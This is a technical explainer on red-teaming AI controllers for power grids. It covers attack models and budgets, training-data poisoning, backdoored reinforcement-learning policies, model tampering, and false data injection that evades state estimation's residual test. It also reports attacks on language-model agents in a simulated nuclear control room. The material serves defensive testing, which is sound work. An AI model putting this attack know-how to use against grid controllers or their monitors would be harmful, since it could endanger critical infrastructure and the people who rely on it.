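# Red-teaming AI controllers for power grids: methods, attack models and the limits of what tests show

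## What AI controllers do on a power grid, and what it means to red-team them

An AI controller for a power grid is a machine-learning system that chooses or recommends actions on the grid's equipment, such as setting a generator's output, changing how lines connect inside a substation, or scheduling when a battery charges. Red-teaming such a controller means deliberately searching for conditions under which it harms the grid, with people or programs acting as the attacker. A good exercise finds both accidental and malicious conditions, since a broken sensor can cause the same wrong action as a falsified one.

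### How operators run a grid

A grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. A mismatch makes the grid's frequency drift away from 60 Hz in North America or 50 Hz in Europe, and fast automatic controls correct the small drifts. Over longer periods, human operators forecast demand, schedule generators to meet it and adjust the schedule during the day, a job the industry calls dispatch.

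Besides balancing supply and demand, operators must keep line loads and voltage within limits. Every line has a thermal limit, because current heats the metal. When a line carries too much, protection equipment disconnects it, and its power moves at once to neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn. A local fault can grow into a blackout this way. For voltage, *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, gives a band of ±5% around the nominal value as an example. Voltage varies from place to place, unlike frequency, which the whole grid shares. Operators hold voltage steady largely with reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that sustains electric and magnetic fields and delivers no net energy.

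Operators also prepare for failures that have not happened yet. Under the N-1 rule, the grid must survive the loss of any single major element with everything else still inside its limits. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, turn the rule into a number, using data from the Dutch transmission operator TenneT. For a grid layout *g* and an hour *t*, they remove each element in turn, calculate the flow on every line, divide it by that line's thermal limit and keep the largest ratio:

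LF₁(*g*, *t*) = max over all lines *b* of *u_b*(*g*, *t*)

Here *u_b* is the loading of line *b* under the single outage that loads it most. A value below 100% means only that no single outage on the list overloads a line. The calculation uses DC power flow, a simplified linear model that leaves out voltage. Groeneveld and colleagues warn that a pass does not certify voltage margins, dynamic stability or the behaviour of protection equipment.

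These decisions rely on a loop of measurements and commands. Sensors in substations send power flows, voltages and switch positions to the control room over a telemetry system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). A calculation called state estimation reconciles these redundant, noisy measurements into one consistent picture of the grid. Software checks that picture against the limits, an operator decides what to do, and the control room sends commands to breakers, transformers and generators. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) lists the operator's tasks as collecting data, evaluating the grid's state, forecasting, scheduling, dispatching and transferring power.

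An AI controller usually sits between the estimate of the grid's state and the commands sent to equipment. Errors from earlier in the control loop therefore enter the controller as if they were correct data, and the equipment carries out the resulting commands unless something checks them first.

### Three jobs for a controller

AI controllers work with some of the kinds of controls that grid operators have long used. *Part II Operational Security* of the system operation regulation in British law lets a transmission operator redispatch generation, ask power stations to change their voltage set point or reactive output, and have distribution companies block the automatic voltage control of their transformers when voltage is at risk of collapse.

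Dispatch and topology control deal with overloaded lines on the high-voltage grid, on time scales from a day ahead down to a few minutes. An operator who expects an overload can redispatch, which means paying one generator to produce less and another to produce more. Changing the topology is cheaper. In a substation, lines connect to heavy conductors called busbars. Opening the coupler between two busbars splits one electrical junction into two, which changes how power spreads over the same lines. A lot of money is at stake. *Network Topology Optimisation*, a benchmarking report by Great Britain's system operator, NESO, puts the cost of balancing the British transmission system at £2,506 million for 2023/24.

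An AI controller that reconfigures a power grid observes the loading of each line and often also the present connections, generation and demand. It can switch lines, regroup busbars and, in some designs, change generator output. Choosing an action is difficult because there are so many options. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) uses a test grid with 14 substations and 405 switching actions. *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) uses a library of 66,978 actions for a grid with 36 substations.

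Researchers commonly train such controllers by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). In the 14-substation grid of Zetto and colleagues, a simulator supplies the loading of every line, and the controller does nothing while all of them stay below 98% of their limits. Once a line passes that threshold, the controller simulates up to 250 continuations and picks a switching action. The simulator then works out the new flows and moves on one step. The controller receives a reward for each step the grid survives, and a blackout ends the episode. Training makes the choices that led to survival more likely, and after about 40 million steps the result is a policy, a mapping from observations to actions. A full run is 8,064 steps, or four weeks at five minutes a step. The simulated grid lasts on average 847 steps with no intervention and 7,937 under the best controller.

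The choice of reward matters a good deal when testing a controller. The best result above came from a simple survive-or-fail reward; a reward combining several objectives reached only 4,484 steps. According to Groeneveld and colleagues, TenneT's planners judge a switching plan by its worst N-1 loading, the number of busbar couplers open at once, the number of switching moments, and the hours spent away from the normal layout. Switching wears out equipment and carries a small risk of error. A policy that keeps the simulated grid running through constant switching can get a perfect score and still be useless in a control room, so a red team has to state whose definition of failure it is using.

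Voltage control happens mostly on the local distribution network and runs faster, over seconds to minutes. Rooftop solar can raise the voltage on a street at midday, and peak demand in the evening can lower it. The controller observes voltages at points along the network and the output of nearby solar panels and batteries. It can adjust voltage regulators and the reactive power of inverters, the electronics that connect panels and batteries to the grid. The reward typically subtracts a penalty for each voltage outside the permitted band, and often another for energy lost in the network. Stewart and colleagues call voltage control a natural fit for reinforcement learning because each adjustment affects the next.

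Demand response shifts the timing of electricity use by minutes to hours. The controller observes prices or grid signals, forecasts, and the state of the devices it controls, such as a battery's charge or a building's temperature. It can delay charging, heating or cooling. It is usually rewarded for lowering the bill or peak demand and penalised for discomfort. A single device has little effect on the grid, but thousands that follow the same policy can switch at the same moment. Stewart and colleagues list synchronised responses that destabilise frequency or voltage among the operational risks of AI.

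### Acting, recommending and answering questions

A controller may send its choice straight to the equipment or recommend it to a dispatcher, who may refuse it. TenneT's GridOptions is an example of the second arrangement, although it is a conventional optimiser and not a learned policy. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes how the software takes the next day's forecasts in the evening and calculates line loadings for the possible layouts of nine substations on part of the Dutch 110 kV grid. The software narrows the possible plans to about 20 or 30, checks these with the full simulator that TenneT already uses, and displays them on a dashboard. The operator picks one, possibly using information that the software never had.

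A red team has to test the two arrangements differently. A bad action from an autonomous controller reaches the grid unless another safeguard stops it. A bad recommendation does harm only if a person accepts it, so the test has to include that person, or at least a realistic assumption about how often a tired dispatcher would approve it. Human approval gives less protection than it appears to if it becomes a habit. Stewart and colleagues warn that reliance on AI can reduce manual checks and let faults go unnoticed until they are critical. They also describe a hybrid in which a neural network proposes an action and a physics-based calculation verifies it before the system carries it out.

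Intermediate forms also exist. Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* describes AINETUS, an assistant from a project that covers both joint decisions by people and software and autonomous operation under human supervision. AI4REALNET (2026), a European research project on AI for critical infrastructure, holds that humans remain accountable throughout.

Language-model assistants read and write text but do not set switches. EPRI (2026), the American electricity industry's research institute, offers a tool called aLLarMa that sorts control-room alarms and answers plain-English questions about them. The California system operator CAISO is piloting OATI Genie, which Stewart and colleagues say extracts the relevant facts from free-form outage reports and puts them alongside system data. A wrong answer from such a tool can mislead an operator, but it doesn't affect line flows or voltages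 until someone acts on it, so testing for wrong answers means checking the tool's text.

The case for using machine learning in grid control rests on operators' workload and on speed. Marot, Rozier and colleagues at the French operator RTE argue in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* that operators face more information, uncertainty and coordination than traditional supervision can handle. AI4REALNET adds that conventional tools can be too slow to optimise topology in real time. The speed argument has some support. On the 36-substation benchmark, Dogoulis and Cordy get 94.6% of the reward of an exhaustive one-step search in about one two-hundredth of the decision time. But the exhaustive search took only 184 milliseconds a step, a delay too short to matter to a dispatcher. The argument is stronger for national grids with thousands of nodes and weaker for day-ahead planning,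 where Groeneveld and colleagues compute every optimal trade-off for a heavily congested day in under three minutes, once the line loadings are available. Their exact method also found plans with few switching actions and no overloads that an evolutionary search missed.

### How far deployment has gone

Learned topology control is still at the research stage. The standard benchmark is Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions held in simulation between 2019 and 2023, and the 2026 papers by Zetto and colleagues and by Dogoulis and Cordy report results from that simulator. Zetto and colleagues' controller nearly solves the 14-substation case, but they conclude that a reliable system needs hand-written rules as well as reinforcement learning.

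NESO's late-2025 benchmarking report counts 13 transmission operators with partly developed and operational topology optimisers, and cites one North American tool that saved $100 million in congestion costs. But it describes the tools as confined to test environments or limited control-room support, and not integrated into the energy management systems that run the grid. Typically a support team runs the software and advises the operators. Only a handful of operators are trying machine learning for this purpose, all at an early stage. NESO's own recommended plan calls for a basic tool for line overloads by March 2028 and continues until April 2036.

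Trials, such as CAISO's pilot, are more common among assistants. Choi's slides of June 2026 show an alarm tool from the US national laboratory NLR that runs on a local AI model. In 2026 the vendor of Genie convened a panel at an engineering conference in Montreal on what is running in control rooms. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* presents the panel as field experience with generative and agentic AI, which is not evidence about controllers that move power. NESO is also working with Tapestry, an Alphabet project, to bring AI into dispatch, but NESO's *The Volta programme* describes the work as an innovation programme.

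The clearest claim of a closed loop in daily use comes from the distribution side. According to Stewart and colleagues, the utility Entergy Louisiana runs a system that processes smart-meter data to predict transformer failures, reroute power and dispatch crews, and it has reportedly prevented 536 outages. They took that figure from the trade press, with no explanation of how prevented outages were counted. Their white paper also lists commercial products for demand response and even autonomous grid control, as of July 2025. Some of these products may only give advice, however, and Stewart and colleagues judge that utilities are generally cautious about fully autonomous optimisation. A red-team result from these years therefore most likely concerns a research controller in a simulator, at least for the high-voltage grid.

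### What counts as red-teaming

NESO's list of general weaknesses in machine learning for topology control includes vulnerability to data perturbations and fragility when the network changes. Stewart and colleagues recommend adversarial testing during development, which means feeding the model slightly corrupted or hostile inputs to see whether it still works. They also note that there is no standard way to test AI for safe grid use across all scenarios. A red team fills part of that gap. It first defines an attack model, which specifies what the attacker can see, what they can change and by how much, and what they want. It then searches for the worst outcome possible within those limits.

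An accuracy benchmark measures average performance on ordinary cases. Zetto and colleagues, for example, report an average of 7,937 steps, with a spread of 515 steps that suggests some scenarios end in blackout well before the four weeks are up. Those scenarios lower the benchmark score only slightly, but a red team would start with them, work out what they have in common and try to produce more.

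A penetration test checks whether an intruder can get into the network, for example through a weak password or an unpatched server. Red-teaming a controller usually assumes the intruder already has some access and examines what damage that access would allow. A system can do well on one test and badly on the other. Strong network defenses may not stop a single faulty sensor from misleading the controller, and a controller on a poorly defended network may still have to pass a physical check before every action.

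Reliability studies are the closest to red-teaming, since they also cover equipment failures. But the N-1 check uses the same list of outages for every controller and assumes that the data about the grid's state is correct. Unlike a storm, a red team can pick the line whose loss a particular policy handles worst and corrupt the measurements at the same moment to hide that loss.

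## Setting the scope of a test: the attacker's access, budget and goal

An attacker who can change anything on a simulated grid can always black it out, so the operator learns nothing about the controller from a test without limits. Testers therefore agree on limits beforehand. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025), classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attack model for a grid controller has to specify the same things, along with an attack budget, which limits how much the attacker may change and how often. Before settling any of this, the testers have to decide exactly what they are attacking.

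### Which system is under test

The narrowest test covers only the model. Testers feed it altered inputs and record which actions it selects. Each run takes little computation, so they can do thousands and find weak spots quickly. But these tests are a poor guide to harm, because on a real grid a safety check might reject a bad action before it took effect.

A wider test includes those checks. State estimation may throw out a measurement that contradicts its neighbours, and a power-flow calculation may reject an action that would overload a line. Testers have to connect the checks exactly as the control room does. If the power-flow check works from the same falsified line loadings as the controller, it will probably approve the controller's mistake. Testers can easily miss this in a simulator, where the true state of the grid is always available, and a check that runs on true data will seem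 far more effective than it really is.

The widest test covers the whole control loop, including the people. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025), a paper from the AI4REALNET project, describes such a loop for relieving overloaded lines. A dispatcher watches the network at five-minute intervals and receives a recommendation with its predicted effect and a confidence level. The dispatcher then accepts it, asks for an explanation or looks for another action. In the paper's simulated test, however, the controller's choice takes effect without going through a dispatcher. This simplification is sensible for comparing attacks, but it means the scores are for an autonomous controller, and the system described above, which advises a dispatcher, might do better or worse.

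An experiment from another industry suggests that testing each layer separately and combining the results afterwards is risky too. In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) attacked teams of language-model agents that ran a simulated nuclear control room. They tested the agents together with a rule-based classification of actions, a stand-in for human approval and whatever defences were active. Between 8.7% and 12.1% of attack sessions ended with the plant losing a critical safety function, depending on the model. The same guardrails could lower the attackers' success against one model and raise it against another. The plant was an abstract text simulation and the human approver was a set of rules, so the percentages mean little for a grid. The more relevant finding is that the guardrails' effect depended on the model, so an operator who swaps the model behind an unchanged safety check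 needs to test the new combination.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box test gives the attacker access to the controller's internal parameters, and a black-box test does not. The NIST taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) adds a grey-box category, which usually means the attacker has partial knowledge of the controller.

Researchers use the labels "white-box" and "black-box" loosely. In *Data Poisoning*, a review of attacks on grid software, Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the original data set and black-box if the attacker has to estimate it. In Lee and colleagues' white-box setting, the attacker sees the full state of the plant and the messages between agents but cannot read the agents' instructions. Tjhay and colleagues call their attacks black-box, but one of the attacks involves changing each input slightly up and down and observing how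 the controller's score for its preferred action changes. An outsider who sees only which switches move could not observe that score. It is safer to list what the attacker gets: the parameters, the training data, the scores behind each action or only the action itself, the settings of the safety checks, and the number of times it may query the controller.

The scope of a test should list the attacker's knowledge of the grid separately. *HKD-ACPA* (2026), a study of attacks that disconnect lines, assumes that the attacker knows the connections and electrical properties of only the area it targets. This is a much weaker assumption than knowledge of the whole grid.

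Black-box access is usually closer to what an outsider has, but white-box access is the better place for a defender to start, because it exposes weaknesses in fewer runs and does not rely on the model staying secret. Lee and colleagues include white-box access as an upper bound on what an attacker could do. A later black-box round can show how many of those weaknesses an outsider might have found. Secrecy also protects less if attacks carry over between controllers. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) examines this by using learned attackers against different controllers on the same grid.

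### Where the attacker can act

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by target: the environment, observations, rewards, actions or policy. On a power grid, it helps to split these targets further because different people own and protect their parts.

| Where the attacker acts | What it can change | How often grid studies test it |
|---|---|---|
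| Training data | The historical records, simulated scenarios or rewards from which the controller learns | Seldom |
| Model and updates | The controller's parameters or software after training | Rarely |
| Measurements | The line loadings, voltages and switch positions that the controller reads | Commonly |
| Forecasts and prices | Predicted demand, weather and solar output, or market signals | Commonly for forecasting models, less often for complete controllers |
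| Commands | Instructions on their way from the controller to the equipment | Seldom, since studies tend to assume a secure path |
| Field devices | The behaviour of inverters, batteries, chargers and meters | Sometimes, mainly on distribution networks |
| Physical grid | Which lines and generators are in service | Commonly, as lost lines |

The last column is a judgement based on published research, not a count. Distributed energy resources make the lower rows more important. According to *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026), decentralisation has significantly expanded the attack surface, and the grid and its software now interact on faster time scales.

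An attacker's position in the system affects what it would try to do. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026), a paper on energy forecasting, describes an attacker at the end devices who falsifies readings to push a forecast outside its tolerance band. An attacker at a local control centre may make smaller, gradual changes that bias battery dispatch or market bids. A red team that only tries sudden jumps would miss this slow bias.

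An attack can also combine several points. The attacker in HKD-ACPA disconnects lines and, in the same monitoring cycle, blocks or falsifies measurements to mislead the software that locates the damage. A controller could pass separate tests of lost lines and false measurements and still fail when both happen together. Seven attack points make 21 possible pairs, so testers have to choose which to test. They could reasonably start with pairs that one intruder could reach from the same place.

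### Poisoned training data and altered models

False measurements mislead a controller that may otherwise be sound, while poisoning and tampering damage the controller itself. An ordinary performance test can miss that damage completely.

In training-data poisoning, the attacker alters some of the data from which the controller learns. Agah and colleagues describe attacks on machine learning as a search for the small change *δ* that makes the model's error as large as possible:

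maximise *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) over *δ*

Here *x* is the input, *y* the output, *θ* the model's parameters and *L* the loss, a measure of error. An attack on a running model leaves *θ* unchanged, and the model returns to normal once the false input stops. During training, the model learns from the altered input *x* + *δ*, which changes *θ*, and the flaw remains after the attack ends.

Some poisoning makes a controller perform worse. Agah and colleagues cite work by Gunn and colleagues in which poisoning an agent that learns to set energy prices could stall its learning, lose it money or increase peak demand. An operator has a fair chance of noticing these effects. A backdoor is harder to spot. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) defines a backdoored policy as one that acts like a clean policy on normal inputs but switches to behaviour the attacker chose when a trigger appears. The trigger can be a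 single observation or a sequence over several steps. In *Execute Order 66* (2022), altering a small amount of training data produced agents that played Atari games well until they encountered a chosen trigger.

An attacker can tamper with a model without access to its training. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes an attacker who changes the parameters after training ends, when they are still sound. For a grid controller, that could happen in a supplier's update or wherever the operator stores the model file. A clean training record therefore doesn't guarantee that the file now running is unaltered.

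Evidence from power grids is limited. Agah and colleagues found much less research on poisoning than on false inputs at run time, which they attribute to an assumption that training is secure. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, planted backdoors in forecasting models and disrupted three simulated tasks on distribution networks. They call this threat largely unexplored in power system operation. Their models predicted the output of distributed energy resources, and a separate optimiser made the decisions, so the result does not directly apply to a learned controller. It does show that an operator with a conventional optimiser can still be exposed through the forecast.

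Backdoors need a different kind of test. Testers who don't know the trigger would have to guess it from an enormous number of possible inputs, and good benchmark scores are no evidence that a model has no backdoor. A more practical test is to have a separate group plant a known backdoor in a copy of the model and see whether the operator's acceptance procedure finds it. The operator can also compare the cryptographic fingerprint of the running file with that of the approved version, which detects tampering after approval but not poisoning before it.

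### The case for testing only falsified inputs

Tjhay and colleagues deliberately leave out most of these attack points. They argue that reward functions and models sit in secure IT systems, where an operator can quickly restore or retrain them. Commands go through operational systems with high security standards, and attackers know too little about the grid's layout to exploit these commands well. But inputs remain vulnerable to small changes, and real grids often have missing or wrong data even without an attacker.

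The point about bad data is the strongest part of the argument, because testing the controller with falsified inputs is useful to the operator even if no one ever attacks. The rest of the argument depends on who runs the controller. Spending a limited test budget on inputs makes sense for a transmission operator that trains the controller on its own premises with data it can trace, approves every update, and sends commands along a path with independent protection.

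Many operators won't meet those conditions. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its counterparts in six other countries, warns that attackers can manipulate AI data, models and deployment software. Some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection, and some operators host models in a public cloud. An operator who buys such a product does not control the system where the model runs. Agah and colleagues add that the usual argument for secure, centralised training doesn't fit setups with several learning agents. Operators may also be wrong to assume that attackers don't know the grid, since CISA lists network diagrams and other engineering files among the data that adversaries value highly.

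Quick restoration also offers limited reassurance, because someone first has to notice that the model is bad, and a backdoored controller shows no sign of a problem until the trigger appears. Retraining it on the same poisoned data may reintroduce the backdoor.

*Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (2025) makes a similar assumption about commands. The attacker controls at least two unknown nodes, and the defender disconnects some customers to keep the grid stable. The study assumes that the defender mostly keeps this ability, because the attacker probably needs the same communication network and so can't disable it completely. This is plausible for an attacker who wants to shut the network down, but less convincing for one who keeps it running and alters individual commands.

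A test restricted to inputs does not cover poisoned training, altered models, false commands, real equipment failures or any combination of them. Tjhay and colleagues cite Article 15 of the EU's AI Act as their starting point, but their test addresses only deceptive inputs. Article 15 also covers manipulated training data and pre-trained components. An operator who relies on network security for everything else needs separate evidence that the security works, such as a penetration test of the path used to deliver updates.

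### How much the attacker may change, and how often

One of Tjhay and colleagues' two optimised attacks makes small changes at every step and can alter each measurement by up to 10%. For a true value *xᵢ* and a falsified value *x′ᵢ*, the rule is:

|*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ 0.10 × |*xᵢ*|

The other attacker, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, keeps to this cap for small changes but can also replace readings with zero or a very large number.

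Even a small change to a reading can matter near a controller's threshold for acting. If an attacker can change readings by up to 10%, a line at 105% of its limit could appear to be at 94.5%, and a controller with a 98% threshold, like Zetto and colleagues', would not respond to the overload.

The 10% figure comes from earlier work by Zheng and colleagues, who stated that state estimation cannot detect changes up to that size. It makes sense to tie the budget to detection, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden faces the same limit. But the threshold surely varies with the sensors and the grid, so an operator should measure it on its own system rather than copy the 10% figure.

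Besides capping the size of each change, the budget has to set how many values the attacker can falsify at once, how long each change lasts, and how long the attacker must wait before trying again. Changing one measurement by 10% is very different from changing all of them by 10%. For lost lines, a budget might be one line every 50 steps, or roughly every four hours at five minutes a step. For poisoning, it would be a share of the training records. The budget also has to limit the attacker's effort. Lee and colleagues, for example, allow up to ten messages in a session.

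If a test uses only one attack budget, whether the controller passes may depend on a fairly arbitrary number. Repeating the attack at budgets of 2%, 5%, 10% and 15% shows where harm begins, and the operator can compare that point with what its detectors catch. Random errors of the same size are a useful comparison. If they do as much damage as an optimised attack, the controller has a reliability problem even without an attacker.

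### What counts as harm

*Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) considers two attacker goals for learned voltage and topology controllers: distorting the controller's action, and steering the power flow on a line towards a target. A distorted action isn't necessarily harmful, because several actions are often acceptable. Similarly, Chen and colleagues stress that forecast error is not the same as operational damage, since an error at a quiet hour may do no harm.

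It is best to define harm by what happens on the grid, such as undelivered energy, time above a thermal limit or voltage outside the permitted band. Lee and colleagues do the equivalent by measuring harm from the simulated plant's state. They also record unsafe actions that occur without an attack as baseline behaviour, so the controller's everyday mistakes don't count towards the attacker's success rate.

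Two measures turn harm into a number. Let *C*(0) be the controller's score without an attack, *C*(*a*) its score under attack *a*, and *B*(*a*) the best score that any controller could achieve under the same attack. Then:

performance drop = *C*(0) − *C*(*a*)

excess loss = *B*(*a*) − *C*(*a*)

Tjhay and colleagues measure the drop in performance, calculated from the total reward over an episode. Excess loss measures how much of the damage a better controller could have avoided.

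In an invented example, a region's customers need 1,000 MWh in a day, and the controller is scored on the energy delivered. Without an attack, it delivers all of it. In one test, the attacker disconnects a line to a town, and the remaining lines can't carry enough power. Even a perfect controller could deliver only 720 MWh, and this one delivers 700. In another test, the grid stays intact, but false measurements lead the controller to disconnect customers unnecessarily.

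| Test | Without attack | Under attack | Best achievable | Performance drop | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost line | 1,000 | 700 | 720 | 300 | 20 |
| False measurements | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

Losing the line causes three times the performance drop that the false measurements do, but no controller could have saved 280 of the 300 MWh. Retraining could recover at most 20 MWh, and the town really needs another line. The false measurements do less damage, but all of it comes from the controller's decisions, so an engineer with time to fix only one weakness in the software should fix how the controller handles false measurements.

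Performance drop can also make a bad controller look robust. If a controller delivers only 800 MWh with or without the false measurements, its drop is zero and its excess loss is 200. The full relationship is:

performance drop = [*B*(0) − *B*(*a*)] + [excess loss under attack − excess loss without attack]

The first bracket is the damage no controller could prevent, and the second is the extra error the attack causes in this controller.

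Excess loss is harder to calculate because nobody knows the exact best achievable score for a large grid. An optimiser given the whole attack in advance sets a standard no real controller could meet, so comparing against it exaggerates the tested controller's fault. Comparing against the best result from several existing controllers understates the fault and gives a minimum for the excess loss. For false measurements, the testers must also decide whether the comparison controller receives the true data. In the example it does, so the 100 MWh includes the effect of the tested controller's failure to detect the falsification.

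### A scope statement for an invented controller

*Learning new attack vectors from misuse cases with deep reinforcement learning* (Veith, Wellßow and Uslar, 2023) uses a template for recording attacks on power grids, adapted from an industry standard for describing how people use a system. The template adds fields for hostile actors, the worst-case threat and its likelihood. The statement below borrows those fields and includes rules of engagement, the conditions under which testers work and stop. These rules follow CISA's advice to begin on dedicated test infrastructure, move on to realistic non-production systems with hardware-in-the-loop, and use production systems only after sufficient testing elsewhere. The controller, the region and all the numbers are invented.

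| Item | Agreed terms |
|---|---|
| Controller | Eastmoor Assistant, version 4. It recommends switching and redispatch every five minutes, and a dispatcher approves each action. |
| Question | Can an intruder with limited access make the assistant cause or worsen an overload, and which layer stops it? |
| System under test | Three configurations: the model alone; the model with state estimation and the power-flow check; the full loop, with six dispatchers on a training simulator. |
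| Hostile actors | An outsider with access to the measurement network, and a supplier's employee who can alter an update. |
| Knowledge | White-box round: parameters, training data and check settings. Black-box round: recommended actions only, with 10,000 queries. |
| Measurement and forecast budget | Up to five measurements at a time, 10% each, for 30 minutes, once every four hours. Forecast errors no larger than the worst of the past year. |
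| Line budget | One lost line per simulated day, alone or together with false measurements. |
| Training and model budget | Changes to 1% of the training records and one altered update, both in a separate copy. |
| Exclusions | Commands and field devices. The security team will test the command path in spring. Nobody has tested the field devices, so the findings must list them as an open risk. |
| Harm | Main measure: customers lose supply, or a line exceeds its limit for 15 minutes. Also recorded: a worst N-1 loading above 100%, and switching with no benefit. |
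| Damage measures | Performance drop and excess loss, in MWh delivered. An optimiser with true grid data supplies the best achievable score. |
| Comparison runs | The same 200 simulated days with no attack, and again with random errors of equal size. |
| Worst case and likelihood | Loss of supply across the region. The operator rates this as unlikely and will revise the rating after the test. |
| Test environment | An isolated copy with no route to live control systems and no live passwords. Tests with real equipment need a second written approval. |
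| Stopping | The control-room manager or the lead tester can stop the exercise at any time. Testers stop at once if any signal leaves the test network. |
| People | Dispatchers consent beforehand. They know that attacks will occur but not when. |
| Reporting | Testers log every attempt, including failures. They tell the control-room manager within one working day if the live version shares a weakness. |
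| Clean-up | Testers hand over the logs, then delete the altered models and their copies of the grid data. |

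## Falsified measurements: tests that change what the controller sees

An attacker who cannot reach a breaker may still get the controller to open it by falsifying the measurements the controller acts on. Engineers call this false data injection. Nothing on the grid changes until the controller responds to the false data, so the damage depends on how it responds and on whether anything detects the false data first. Control rooms already check for bad data with the residual test, which engineers developed to detect faulty meters. A tester has to know what this test misses before choosing which false readings to try.

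### The residual test, with two meters

State estimation uses a model that links the meter readings to the state of the grid. In its simplified linear form, the model is:

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *z* is the list of readings and *x* the list of unknown quantities that describe the grid, such as voltage angles. The matrix *H* depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties, and *e* is the measurement error. A grid has more readings than unknowns, so normally no *x* fits all of them exactly. The software finds the best fit, *x̂*, giving more weight to the more accurate meters. It then calculates the residual, which is the overall gap between the actual readings and the readings that *x̂* would produce:

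*r* = ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖

If *r* exceeds a threshold *τ*, the software flags the set of readings as containing at least one bad one. A lower threshold catches smaller errors but causes more false alarms by rejecting valid but noisy readings.

Suppose two equally accurate meters measure the flow on the same line, in megawatts. The best estimate is then their average.

| Case | Meter A | Meter B | Estimate | Residual |
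|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest readings | 100 | 102 | 101 | 1.4 |
| Meter A raised by 20 | 120 | 102 | 111 | 12.7 |
| Both meters raised by 20 | 120 | 122 | 121 | 1.4 |

With a threshold of 5, the test catches the change to one meter. It misses the change to both, although the estimate is now wrong by 20 MW instead of 10. The test measures only how well the two meters agree, and they agree as well as they did before the change.

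Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the same thing happens on a grid of any size under the linear model. If the attacker adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings, the estimate moves from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*, and the residual becomes:

‖(*z* + *a*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*)‖ = ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖

The added terms cancel, so the residual stays the same however large *c* is. In the toy case, *H* is a column of two ones and *c* is 20. Power engineers already had methods for handling several bad readings that mask one another, but those methods also relied on bad readings to leave a large residual.

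Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker has to know *H*, which is generally hard to obtain, and has to alter the right meters before state estimation runs. But in their simulations, altering a small fraction of the meters was usually enough to shift one chosen quantity on a test grid with 300 buses (the nodes where lines, generators and customers connect).

Later work suggests that the need for inside knowledge protects grids less than it seemed to. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows that, in the full nonlinear alternating-current model *z* = *h*(*x*) + *e*, the residual measures the distance between the readings and the set of all readings that the laws of power flow allow. Any falsified readings that stay close to that set can therefore pass, however they were produced. Xiao and Weng generated such readings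 for simulated grids of 14 to 200 buses, using historical data and the general form of the power-flow equations but not the exact model of the grid. The limit also applies to newer learned detectors that check readings for physical consistency. They conclude that operators need other defences alongside consistency tests.

### What makes a false reading realistic

The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to whether an operator's software would notice it, yet most tests of AI controllers limit only size. Take a substation that receives 100 MW on one line and sends out 60 MW and 40 MW on two others. An attacker allowed to change each measurement by up to 10% could report 110 MW arriving and 54 MW and 36 MW leaving. Every reading is within the limit, but 20 MW is unaccounted for, and a state estimator with enough spare readings would probably raise an alarm. The same limit rules out reporting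 120 MW arriving and 72 MW and 48 MW leaving, even though those readings balance at that substation. A test that limits only size can include attacks that would fail on a real grid and exclude some that would succeed.

According to *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, changes that easily fool an image classifier may not work against a detector of false grid data, because they also have to obey the physics and go unnoticed. For example, neighbouring power flows must add up, unlike neighbouring pixels in a photograph.

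Testers can run every altered set of readings through the operator's own state estimator and residual test, then report the attacks that passed separately from those the test caught. Results for the caught attacks are still useful, since real sensors also fail in inconsistent ways and a detector may be out of service. But a high controller failure rate among them doesn't show how the controller would perform against an intruder who can evade the test.

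An attacker who alters readings on their way to the control room has to get past the residual test, but one who alters the data between the state estimator and the controller does not, because the test has already run. Many published experiments change the controller's input directly. The scope of the exercise should state where it assumes the false data enters.

### How a test searches for harmful changes

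Whatever the method, each step of the simulation goes roughly like this:

1. The simulator calculates the true state of the grid.
2. The attacking program makes an altered copy of the readings, within its budget.
3. The controller chooses an action from the altered copy.
4. The simulator applies that action to the true grid and moves on.

The testers then compare the run with an unattacked run that had the same demand and generation. The methods differ only in how they carry out the second step.

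The simplest tests inject random faults. Tjhay and colleagues built a program that, with a set probability at each step, picks one reading of generation, demand or line flow. It sets the reading to zero in a fifth of cases, as if the sensor had failed, and otherwise multiplies it by a random factor. The fault lasts six steps on average, or half an hour. Because the program doesn't search for weaknesses, it provides a baseline for how a controller handles ordinary bad data.

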